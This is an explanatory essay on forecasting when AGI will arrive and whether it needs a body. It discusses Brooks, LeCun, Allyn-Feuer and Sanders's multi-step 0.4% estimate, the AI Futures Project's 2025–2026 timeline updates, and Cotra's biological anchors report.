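Rodney Brooks has worked on robots with bodies for about forty years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. For the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked AI experts by what year there would be a 50% chance that AGI exists. Eighteen answered and five declined, according to the chapter on the Packt website. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense," according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018).

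Brooks later decided that he had been too hasty. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, written in 2019, he said he wished he had answered 2300. (The average of the 18 answers was 2099. Without his, it would have been about 2093.)

Brooks argued in that post that AGI ought to be able to drive a car, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread onto the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. That would rule out AGI before about 2049, and Brooks considered driving a very minimal requirement for AGI.

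The argument works only if the definition of AGI includes driving. It also depends heavily on what Urmson meant. A reader replied with an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a 30-to-50-year rollout. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant full autonomy was 30 to 50 years away. If the reader was right, the figure is the time it takes to replace the world's cars, whereas AGI arrives as soon as somebody builds it.

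Brooks's most recent dates are in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which he posted in mid-2026. He made these predictions in 2018 and has not changed the dates since.

| What Brooks is waiting for | His date |
|---|---|
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!") |
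| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands that people exist in the way a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Most of these dates are the earliest that something could happen, rather than median estimates. A forecast of "no earlier than 2048" is consistent with a robot dog arriving in 2049 or in 2500.

Brooks says his predictions have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction can be wrong only if the thing arrives early, so his record is good evidence that he seldom underestimates how fast robots improve, but little evidence of how long the remaining problems will take. He also scores the predictions himself. Since 2025 he has used a separate category for things that seem to have arrived before his date but not in the form people promised, and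 he puts Waymo's taxis in it because they have human helpers.

Brooks's reasons for expecting slow progress are more useful than his dates. Since 1991 he has distinguished between situated robots, which respond directly to the world around them, and embodied robots, whose actions have physical effects that they immediately sense. A conversational robot with a face is situated but hardly embodied. Brooks thinks today's training methods ignore the forces and inertia of real bodies and treat robots like characters in a video game. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He thinks more data won't fix this, because a robot that can safely lift a frail person out of bed also needs better materials and mechanical design.

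Brooks disagrees with LeCun, who believes that a system can learn how the world works by watching it and adapt that knowledge to any body later. Brooks thinks that robot developers are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that world models are a reasonable goal but complains that everyone defines them differently. He is especially scornful of plans to have systems learn one by playing video games, since a game's code already contains a model of its world. If LeCun is right, the delay will last until researchers find a good way for systems to learn from video, which is already plentiful. The delay may also include decades of mechanical engineering if Brooks is right.

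Most of Brooks's reasons are about robots, however, and the clumsiness of robots would delay cognitive AGI only if thinking depends on having a physical body. LeCun's argument applies more directly to cognitive AGI because it is about reasoning and planning.

### How far the choice of believer moves a forecast

Suppose one forecaster takes LeCun's decade for world models and adds five years, for a median of 15 years if a body is needed. The extra five years are a guess, since LeCun has never named a date. Another forecaster uses Brooks's date of 2200, which is 174 years away. Both keep the worked example's median of 5 years if no body is needed, and its spread of 0.9 whether or not one is.

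| Credence in the claim | Body-needed median | Overall median | 90% chance | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 years | 6.8 years | 27 years | 3% |
| 0.3 | 174 years | 8.3 years | 256 years | 28% |

For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI needs physical experience, using Brooks's figure instead of LeCun's moves the overall median by only a year and a half, but makes a wait of more than 50 years about nine times as likely. At 90%, the median is about 14 years with LeCun's figure and 153 with Brooks's, so two people who are equally confident that AI needs physical experience can still expect AGI more than a century apart.

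A forecaster can give each version some probability. With 20% on LeCun's version, 10% on Brooks's and 70% on neither, the median is 7.2 years and the 90th percentile is about 63 years.

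## The view that robots are one of several requirements to be multiplied together

LeCun and Brooks each start from something they think today's AI lacks. A forecaster can instead list everything AGI would need by a certain year, including robots, estimate the chance of each and multiply those chances together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method and puts the chance at 0.4%. It was an entry in a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

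### Ten steps to 0.4%

The contest was about AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called transformative AGI. They took human cost to mean under $25 for what a person does in an hour. This is a much higher standard than matching people at cognitive tasks, because the work includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine that could do everything for $1,000 an hour would not qualify. Debating the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders wrote that AGI by 2043 was "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI.

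| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, if everything above it happens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
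| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The 60% for robots is the chance of getting good, cheap robots in a world that already has the algorithms, fast learning and cheap computing. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact chance that all ten steps succeed, even if the steps affect one another.

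The product is already below 4% before the robot requirement is included. Most of the reduction comes from the $25 step, which divides the product by six. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and that an early AGI might need anything from a ten-thousandth of that to ten thousand times as much. Over much of that range, computing would cost far more than a human worker.

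### What the robot step requires

The robot step requires machines good and cheap enough to replace people in physical jobs. Sanders didn't think existing robots could do most of those jobs, even with a human-level mind in control. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use very little energy and have excellent sensors.

He supported this by pointing out that remote-controlled robots are rare. Plenty of people around the world would operate one for a dollar an hour, he wrote, and a human operator has all the general intelligence the job could need. If employers still aren't using these robots, the problem must be the robots' bodies.

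The argument is clever because it separates a robot's body from its mind. But an operator on another continent works through a delayed video feed, often with no sense of touch, so the connection may cause some of the trouble. An AI inside the robot wouldn't have that handicap. The argument is also only about physical work, so it is not evidence that a mind needs a body to develop.

Sanders was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that how good the robots must be depends on how good the AI is. He thought a very powerful AI could get by with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than ours. After Sanders's answer, Christiano agreed that an AI of merely human ability couldn't match human workers with the robots of the time. So the 60% depends on what sort of AI the earlier steps produce, and a forecaster who expects AI to go well past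 human level should raise it.

### What the learning step requires

The learning step also depends partly on bodies. AI developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewarded for what works. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go this way in days because a computer can represent the board exactly and tell at once who has won. Sanders pointed out that driving has neither advantage. Simulated roads are imperfect, so companies have to send out real cars, and human staff have to judge many of the results. The slow part is repeatedly putting the system into the world, collecting data and retraining it.

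Sanders also struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by mass trial and error on children. For jobs like that, he thought an AGI might need as many years of experience as a person does. If the algorithms didn't arrive until 2038, an AGI would have little time to learn nearly every human job before the deadline.

Christiano didn't see how learning time could prevent AGI within twenty years. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and an adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Thousands of copies of an AI can also practise at once. Judging by existing methods, he thought a system might need about 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, with many copies practising in each. For an hour-long task, that would take a little over a year.

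Sanders accepted that learning wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed. He said it becomes one as the algorithms arrive later and leave fewer years for learning. That is a fair reply, but it makes the 40% depend on when the algorithms arrive, so anyone who expects them by 2030 should raise the learning figure as well. Christiano's estimate is also somewhat optimistic about AI, since it assumes that thousands of copies have somewhere to practise. Ten thousand robots could easily practise stacking shelves at the same time, but it would be much harder to find enough children for ten thousand robots learning to teach swimming.

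### How much of the 0.4% comes from robots

A reader who thinks robots are unnecessary can set their step to 100% and multiply again.

| Steps set to 100% | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots | 0.67% |
| Learning | 1.0% |
| Robots and learning | 1.7% |
| Running cost | 2.5% |
| Algorithms, learning and running cost | 10% |
| Algorithms, learning, running cost and robots | 17% |

Without the robot step, the paper's estimate is still under 1%, so its title would still be accurate. The forecast therefore differs from much more optimistic ones mostly in its assumptions about software and the price of computing.

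Unlike a mixture, the multiplication also leaves out the case where AGI doesn't need robots. It requires robots for every route to success, so p is in effect 1. That is correct for transformative AGI, because the definition includes physical work. One commenter objected that an AI could hire people to do the physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that it would be a little silly to call all human work automated if the boss were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work.

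The 0.4% needs adjusting before it can be used as a forecast of cognitive AGI. Someone with a 30% credence that such an AGI needs robots should set the robot step at 0.3 × 60% plus 0.7 × 100%, or 88%, which raises the total from 0.4% to 0.59%. The learning step would also need to rise, because the AGI would not have to learn physical skills such as swimming, and so would the chip step, because the AGI would have fewer jobs to do.

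A single probability for 2043 doesn't give a distribution over dates, but the authors also estimated a 41% chance by 2100. When a commenter asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought". A lognormal drawn through the 2043 and 2100 figures gives 2.7% for 2053, close to his guess, and has a median of about 2110.

Sanders also explained that he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall eventually because a very long wait would suggest that "some ingredient is still missing and hard to get". A mixture has a long right tail for the same reason, although the published calculation has no separate case for a missing ingredient.

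### Obstacles that delay AGI without preventing it

Christiano objected mainly to the multiplication itself. A war over Taiwan or a shortage of chips would make AGI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible. He thought a forecaster should add up such difficulties and judge whether the total is enough to prevent AGI by then.

He illustrated this with five quantities that each follow a bell curve. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above its average. Someone who thinks all five must be above average for this to happen will multiply one half by itself five times and get about 3%, overlooking that a high value for one can make up for a low value for another.

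Sanders answered that his method used conditional probabilities, which allow for links between steps. Christiano said, correctly, that this didn't help. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all ten steps happen, but they don't show that AGI requires all ten. If the algorithms turn out to be very efficient, AGI may not need a massive increase in chip production, and a forecast that requires both will be too low.

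The authors had tried to avoid this. They considered a wide range of computing needs before settling on a single figure for chips. They also meant their percentages for war, pandemics and depression as the chance that these events wouldn't delay AGI past 2043, which allowed for wars that did little harm.

If cheap, capable robots arrive in 2046, the forecast for 2043 fails under the paper's definition, just as it would if they arrived in 2146. A planner would care a great deal about the difference between those dates. A probability distribution over arrival dates preserves that difference because it includes how late the robots might be, as well as whether they miss the deadline.

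### Research done by AI

Christiano also thought the paper neglected how AI could help with the later steps. People can do research after about 20 years of experience. If AI learned no more efficiently than people but ran ten times as fast, it could do the same after about two years. These AIs could then work on better algorithms, cheaper chips and, if physical jobs were the bottleneck, better robots. He considered this one of the most important considerations in any AGI forecast.

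Sanders expected AI to speed up research, and his estimates for the later steps already assumed some of that. But he doubted the speedup would be enough. By his rough count, OpenAI then had about 400 employees. If AI did half their work, the company would have the equivalent of 800, which he called great but not path-breaking. Even if labour became free, researchers would still need chips to run experiments. He imagined AI research as half labour and half capital, with diminishing returns to each. In the standard economic formula with those shares, quadrupling labour alone only doubles output.

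Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, thought this underestimated AI workers. They could work around the clock, which he thought would make each one three or four times as productive as a person. They could also be copied and share what they learned.

Sanders suggested that his biggest disagreement with Christiano was over how fast AI improves itself, and Christiano agreed. That disagreement matters much more to the forecast than the one over robot bodies. If AI research speeds up everything else, the robot, chip and running-cost steps all become more likely to succeed for the same reason, so a forecaster who sides with Christiano has to raise several probabilities at once.

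### Steps that rise and fall together

Another commenter objected that multiplying probabilities works only for independent events, and that cheap AGI and massive chip production are obviously correlated. The first part is wrong, since conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the events are independent. Sanders agreed with the second part and said the estimates allowed for it. If he hadn't been assuming a world on the way to transformative AGI, he would have put the probability of the chip production step far below 46%.

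But such links are hard to allow for well. The AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed that much of the risk from war came from Taiwan, where one company made the most advanced AI chips. If the world had already expanded chip production massively, as the previous step assumes, Taiwan would probably matter less, so a 30% chance that war derails AGI seemed too high to him. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might have been based too closely on the chip industry of 2023.

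Ngo's second objection is stronger. Half of the list consists of unexpected events that could derail progress toward AGI, but the list includes none that could put it back on track. His examples were an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that pours money into it, and an expensive superintelligence that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs. Giving each a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI within reach by 2043 raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% each would raise it to about 3%.

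Ngo admitted that bad surprises might have a larger effect than good ones. By the paper's own estimates, a world on track for AGI by 2043 is barely on track, so a small setback would make it miss the date, while other worlds may be decades behind. But a forecast this low is very easy to raise, because any neglected route to AGI with a 1% chance of success is more likely than all the listed requirements being met. Sanders replied that including such scenarios was very reasonable and would give much higher estimates.

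### What is wrong with long chains

Several commenters thought the paper was an example of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing enough stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely, even one that has already happened. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 35%, but it falls to 11% if each has an 80% chance. Few people could say whether 80% or 90% is the better estimate for a vague event twenty years away, yet the choice changes the answer by a factor of about three.

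How a forecaster divides up the steps can matter just as much. Suppose someone replaces the robot step with four requirements: good hands, good batteries, good sensors and cheap manufacturing. If each seems 80% likely, multiplying them gives 41%, compared with 60% for robots as a whole, even though nothing about robots has changed. To get back to 60%, the forecaster would have to raise each one to about 88%, to account for the fact that a world that can build good robot hands can probably build good sensors too. People find this adjustment hard, and if they adjust too little at every step, the errors all lower the final estimate.

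Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves wrote that any method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They warned against overlooking other routes to the goal, and against estimating a step's probability without properly assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They believed they had avoided both errors, but Ngo's objections suggest that they made each to at least a small degree.

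The method still has some merit. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had based his warning on only two examples. Businesses often multiply stages, such as when they estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit the website, put something in the basket and pay. Those estimates are usually more accurate than a single guess. But a business can count thousands of customers at every stage, and nobody has such data for the invention of AGI.

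A list of steps also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Christiano could say which of the paper's numbers seemed wrong to him, and the authors invited readers to put in their own. A forecast of "less than 1%" alone would have given him much less to argue with. A forecaster can keep that benefit by using the steps to check their reasoning, while allowing some probability for routes not on the list.

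### The forecast after three years

The estimates date from June 2023, and some of them are now out of date, at least for work done on a computer. Even then, one commenter noted that GPT-4 could write text for far less than $25 an hour. AI now does long programming jobs as well, so the 16% estimate for getting the running cost low enough by 2043 looks much too low for desk work. AI has also proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so the 60% estimate for finding the algorithms looks too low for the mental part of human work.

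Progress on the learning step has been uneven. Developers train models by trial and error on huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems at once, because a computer can check the answers. Sanders had expected fast learning in those conditions. He doubted that systems would quickly learn skills they have to practise in the physical world, and progress there has been slower. In 2023 he said that driverless taxis across the US by 2030 wouldn't change his mind if they remained rare elsewhere, but that cars that could quickly learn to drive in new places with new rules would be strong evidence for AGI. Waymo's spread to five major US cities by 2025 is about what he expected.

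The robot step is still uncertain. If a forecaster keeps it at 60% but treats the algorithms, the learning and the running cost as settled, the paper's remaining numbers give a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Removing the robot step as well raises the chance to 17%. That is an increase of seven percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point in the original calculation, where the other three steps made the total much smaller.

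## The view that forecasts can leave the body out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders needed a robot step because they were forecasting machines that could do physical work. Someone who only wants to know when AI will match people at mental work can leave that step out. Some forecasters go further and make no separate allowance for the chance that mental ability itself depends on a body. The main example is the AI Futures Project, whose model has no term for that chance.

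Forecasters who leave the body out do so mostly for practical reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions common sense, original thinking and continual learning as things today's AI might lack, and says there are far too many such questions to go through. A model with a term for each would consist largely of guesses. The group prefers to extend measured trends and then adjust the result by judgement. If AI lacked something essential, the trends should eventually bend.

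### Milestones without physical work

The group has more or less given up the term AGI because people define it so differently. It forecasts narrower milestones instead.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All the coding at an AI company, which would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to code |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All the research as well, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
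| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
| Superintelligence | The same tasks, but as far above the best humans as twice their lead over the median professional |

TED-AI is the closest of these to AGI. The group counts a system as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare. Remote jobs don't include physical work such as roofing, so a system without a body could qualify.

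### From coding to everything else

The December 2025 model starts from work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of programming task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a person would need. The forecasters extend the trend in this length and guess what length an Automated Coder would have to manage. They then slow the trend because spending, chips and staff can't keep growing at the present rate, and speed it up because AI itself helps with research. They also think the curve must steepen eventually, because an AI that beat people at tasks of any length would have no upper limit on this measure.

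Automating coding doesn't by itself automate research, since somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The group calls this skill research taste. The time from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much research gains from faster coding when experiments have to wait for chips.

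After that, AIs that do research build better ones. Their research taste improves, but new ideas also get harder to find, and the model calculates the net effect. With Lifland's settings and no other source of improvement, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. Extra chips speed up research in either case, and the outcomes range from superintelligence within months to progress that slows down.

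The last step converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else, and the group describes this conversion as "very rough".

A need for a body could hold AI back at several points. If good programming requires an understanding that only physical experience provides, the coding trend will flatten before the Automated Coder arrives. If research taste requires that understanding, AI will write all the code but people will still choose the experiments. If only other expert work requires it, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive on schedule but TED-AI would not. The model assumes none of this happens. It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which would be wrong if AI needed years of physical experience that no algorithm could supply.

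### A year of earlier dates

The group's median dates for the Automated Coder moved a long way in eight months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April move. New models had stayed on the faster trend in task length that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year ones, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

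By August the group had grown uneasy about relying on task length, since nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives their programmers. For the speed-up measure, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

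The starting figure of 2 is uncertain. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. But starting from 1.2 would delay the result by only a year. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by almost two years, so the forecast depends more on the trend continuing than on where it starts.

In November the group brought its dates forward again, mainly because of a METR investigation at Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that METR spent 11 weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff. On the index METR used, which combines many test scores, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and about 29 since October 2025. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranged from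 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the scenario in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) doesn't reach this speed until about five months later. Less than three months earlier, the estimated chance of this speed had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

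They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
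| Extend the speed-ups that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

The group settled on 2027 as the likely year for this milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others did, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company. Anthropic also removed much of METR's best evidence from the public version, saying it could help other developers. According to 凤凰网, METR noted that a published curve supports the 1.9, but that there is much less public evidence for the 80%, and therefore for the 1.7.

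### Robots afterwards

The group thinks robots matter but expects them to come later. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Lifland said that in the 2025 scenario, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, takes up 2027. An industrial explosion follows in 2028, when the AIs, by then superintelligent, design and build robots that build more robots.

Forecasters can set the body aside at first even if their definition of AGI includes physical work. AI research happens on computers, so an AI can take it over without hands and then work on robotics. Forecasters can estimate when cognitive AGI will arrive, then add the time needed to develop capable robots with its help, which may be far less than the time needed without it.

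Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about missing mental abilities. He thinks today's AI may lack the ability to keep learning after training and the ability to learn from little data, but he isn't sure that AI needs either to automate research. Once research speeds up, he expects the missing breakthroughs to follow soon. The same reasoning would apply to bodies. An AI without a body could still design the simulated worlds or train the robots from which its successor learned. Even if AGI needed a body, that requirement might then delay it only a little.

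The argument fails if AI research requires a body. The AI that is supposed to solve the problem then never appears, and progress stalls at the Automated Coder or just after it. There is no sign of this in coding so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of AI capability with a straight-line trend since 2023, and three show strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently because of models trained to reason. Anyone who thought that all advanced thinking needs a body should now be less confident.

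The coding trend is weak evidence about whether LeCun is right, because his doubts about LLMs concern planning, not programming. Choosing a year's worth of experiments looks a lot like planning, so on his view the Automated Coder could arrive on time and the Superhuman AI Researcher could still take much longer. AI that reliably chose better experiments than good human researchers would be much stronger evidence against him.

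### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think further progress will have to wait for data from other fields, so METR's findings at Anthropic should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side.

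He doesn't mention bodies, but physical experience is an obvious example of data that an AI company can't produce by running more code. A brilliant AI researcher could plan how to collect it and use each hour of it better. But somebody would still have to send machines out into the world, which is the slow part of learning that Sanders described.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as METR guessed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported speed-ups as high as 12 times. Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of 7 to show how AI could explain the acceleration, but later calculated that this implied Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2.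 Tadepalli calculates that this implies people work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress speeds up by only 10–12%. The comparison was with an older AI rather than with none, so it understates the full effect, and he accepts that the true figure is probably higher. He suspects that much of the rest of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmarks overstate how well models do ordinary work. He used benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's and Google's models should complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimates with the companies' data on their own research tasks. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. However, Naam had almost no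 comparable data from Anthropic, and the November forecast rests mainly on Anthropic.

LeCun said LLMs would struggle with messy work, so Naam's figures fit his view. They also fit more mundane explanations that have nothing to do with bodies, such as vague instructions and results that are hard to score.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the group about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. He puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Like the group, he expects it to produce a TED-AI quickly once it exists.

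### An allowance for obstacles nobody has named

The modellers don't fully trust their model either. In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, it gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, mostly to allow for mistakes and limits he didn't know about, and partly because data might run short. He had also favoured a later date than the group's previous model, which put a similar milestone at December 2028. His instinct had been 2030, which now looked better to him.

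His correction moved the median by less than two years and the 90th percentile by 23 years. Giving some credence to the claim that intelligence needs a body would have a similar effect, and his correction, like Halstead's allowance for unknown unknowns, may already cover part of that claim. His August forecast still included the correction and left a 10% chance that AI wouldn't take over coding until after October 2070. The equivalent date was January 2050 for Halstead and April 2030 for Kokotajlo.

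Kokotajlo is more skeptical of claims about what AI can't do. He wrote that deep learning has hit walls only in the way Godzilla does, by smashing through them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. These results are a good reason not to move the median forecast much later to allow for unnamed obstacles. They are weaker evidence about the right tail, because 18 months of fast progress can't show whether something will block the final steps to AGI.

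A general allowance is also harder to update, because nobody can tell how much of it is for the possibility that intelligence needs a body. If researchers found that systems trained on robots planned far better than systems trained on text, a reader of Lifland's forecast wouldn't know how much to adjust it. A separate term for that possibility would make this clear.

Leaving the body out of a forecast makes a modest difference for the next year or so. Suppose a forecaster thinks TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if AGI doesn't need a body, which is the middle of the group's 35–65% range, and almost no chance if AGI does need one. A 10% credence in the claim that AGI needs a body lowers the overall chance to 45%, and a 30% credence lowers it to 35%, the bottom of the group's range.

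## The view that forecasts should average rival models and stay broad

The AI Futures Project builds one detailed model and corrects it by judgement. Other forecasters doubt that anyone can pick the right model in advance, so they assign probabilities to several rival accounts of what AGI requires and average the results, using the same arithmetic as the two-case mixture for the necessity claim. These forecasters have taken seriously the possibilities that AGI needs as much computation as all of evolution and that it can never exist, but the best-known forecasts of this kind have no term for a body.

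### Six guesses at the computing power AGI needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists earlier attempts to predict AI from biology, including one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

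Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that many. Nobody knew the answer to the first question. But the human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough, so she made six guesses at that amount, which she called biological anchors.

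| Anchor | What training would have to match | Operations (middle estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | A network with the brain's processing power, trained the way developers train networks now | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
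| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors differ in how much experience an AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. A system that answers questions about a sentence may only need to read that sentence, while one that runs a company could need years. Cotra's range ran from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and she considered this the biggest uncertainty in the report.

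The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 creatures with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor, at the other extreme, implied that systems that already existed had a substantial chance of being transformative. They plainly weren't, so she gave it a weight of only 5%.

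The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low, so all of it goes to late dates.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could buy. She expected its price to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and spending on a single training run to level off at 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed. Averaging over the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. If the "none of these" share contributes nothing before 2100, it accounts for nearly half of the 22% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by then.

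### Why the forecast came out too late

Cotra warned in her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that her numbers were "very much in flux", and two years later she moved her median forecast to about 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation, but that one bad estimate made her date wrong.

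That estimate was of how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, wrote that she had spent the least time on this part, and then rounded the speed down to about 30% a year. Researchers at Epoch AI later measured about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect the effective computing power behind the best AI to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

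Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^35, in the middle of the neural-network range, requires a trillion times more. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would take about 22 years to get there, until 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would take about 12, until 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, built a successor to her model that let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's measurements into that version in 2025, the result was 2030.

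The weights mattered much less, though they look like the most arbitrary part of the report. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days hardly changes the dates, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out.

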